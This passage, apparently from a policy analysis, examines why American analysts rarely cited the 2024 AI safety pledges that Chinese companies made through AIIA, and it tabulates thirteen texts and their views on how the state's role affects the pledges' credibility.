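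That statement is no easier to check than AIIA's pledges. No American can inspect China's nuclear command system for AI, and the statement, like the pledges, sets no penalty for breaking it. It gets more attention partly because its subject is graver and its wording is short and clear, but also because it came from Xi himself, whereas no Chinese leader signed the company pledges. Even when American analysts can't verify a promise, they evidently give some weight to the rank of the person making it. By that standard, the state's part in the 2024 Commitments was too modest to impress them.

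The dialogue was due to begin in September 2026. Governments publish only short accounts of such meetings, so the delegates may have discussed the pledges in private. But none of the American texts written to prepare for the talks proposed the pledges as a starting point, which would have been an easy suggestion to make if the writers thought Beijing firmly supported the pledges.

### The debate about slowing down

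In the autumn, American developers were discussing whether to slow AI development. A column in Jewish World Review that September reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers shared minimum safety standards. Americans who hesitate to slow down usually ask whether China would do the same, so one might have expected Chinese companies' promises to matter more then.

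The column judges Chinese companies by what they publish. Only five of China's ten leading foundation model developers had reported any safety test results with a release over the previous year. The 2024 Commitments would not have settled the question about China anyway, because they contain no promise to pause or hold back a model.

The pledges' absence is most surprising in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) last updated on 13 October 2026. MIRI is a Californian organisation that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The memo collects evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI. It lists speeches by Xi, Premier Li Qiang and a vice premier, the nuclear statement, TC260's third framework, the founding of CnAISDA, and warnings from Chinese scientists, but nothing from DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other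 company.

MIRI may have left the pledges out of its memo because it was looking for signs that the Chinese government might agree to international limits, and so set out to quote the government and prominent individuals. If so, it did not regard a pledge organised by a ministry's think tank as a statement by the government. Someone who held the backing reading would have had good reason to include the pledges. A demand for proof of action can't explain the omission, because most of the memo consists of statements that were easy to make. MIRI probably also knew about the pledges, since the memo's source on CnAISDA's leadership, the June 2025 paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, describes them.

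### The distribution

The table covers thirteen texts from the two years after the companies signed. "No view" means the authors don't say whether the state's role makes the pledges more or less credible.

| Text | Institution or publication | Date | Discusses the pledges? | Effect of the state's role | Evidence the authors look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Carnegie | January 2025 | Yes | Adds weight | Fit with government priorities; later regulation |
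| RAND | RAND | January 2025 | No, but names another AIIA document | No view | Contact between experts |
| Camp and Bachman | Sandia | April 2025 | No, but cites Singer's article | No view | Agreements between governments |
| Singer and colleagues | Carnegie | June 2025 | Yes | Left open | Policy change inside China |
| AI Frontiers | Same three authors | October 2025 | Yes | No view | Compliance by the companies |
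| Knight and Singer | Foreign Affairs | April 2026 | No | No view | Model tests; technical capacity |
| Singer | Carnegie | May 2026 | No | No view | Tests for extreme risks |
| Remler | CNAS | June 2026 | Not in its account of Chinese governance | Reduces trust in Chinese AI generally | American tests of Chinese models |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Brookings | July 2026 | No | No view | Exchange of testing methods |
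| Sheehan | Carnegie | July 2026 | No | No view | Officials' understanding; China's interests |
| DigiChina | Stanford (one of five contributors German-based) | July 2026 | No | No view | New rules and research after the speeches |
| Graylin and colleagues | Asia Society | Summer 2026 | No | No view | Shared tests; evaluators' access to models |
| MIRI | MIRI | October 2026 | No | No view | Statements by officials and scientists |

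Three of the thirteen discuss the pledges in their account of Chinese policy, and Singer wrote or co-wrote all three. One of them clearly treats the state's role as adding credibility. None argues that the pledges are mainly diplomatic messaging, although the June 2025 paper makes a similar claim about the government's support for CnAISDA. American analysts as a group have therefore adopted neither the backing reading nor the messaging reading, and most often focus on something other than the pledges.

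The count is weak evidence. Singer contributed to five of the thirteen texts, and four came from Carnegie. The authors also read each other. MacCarthy and Schonander draw on Knight, Singer, Sheehan and Triolo, so if those four stop mentioning the pledges, a reader who relies on them may never hear of the pledges. The table includes nothing from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hudson Institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies or Congress. Some of their analysts take a harder line on China, so outright distrust may be more common in Washington than the table suggests.

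Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, has paid more attention to the pledges than American analysts have. Its newsletter for early 2025 listed them among the key takeaways, alongside the launch of CnAISDA and a senior official's warning at Davos. Concordia AI follows Chinese AI safety month by month, while most of the American texts from 2026 were prompted by a summit or a conference. An analyst advising Trump on what to say to Xi has little reason to mention the pledges seventeen companies made to AIIA, but might say more about them when writing about how Chinese companies regulate themselves.
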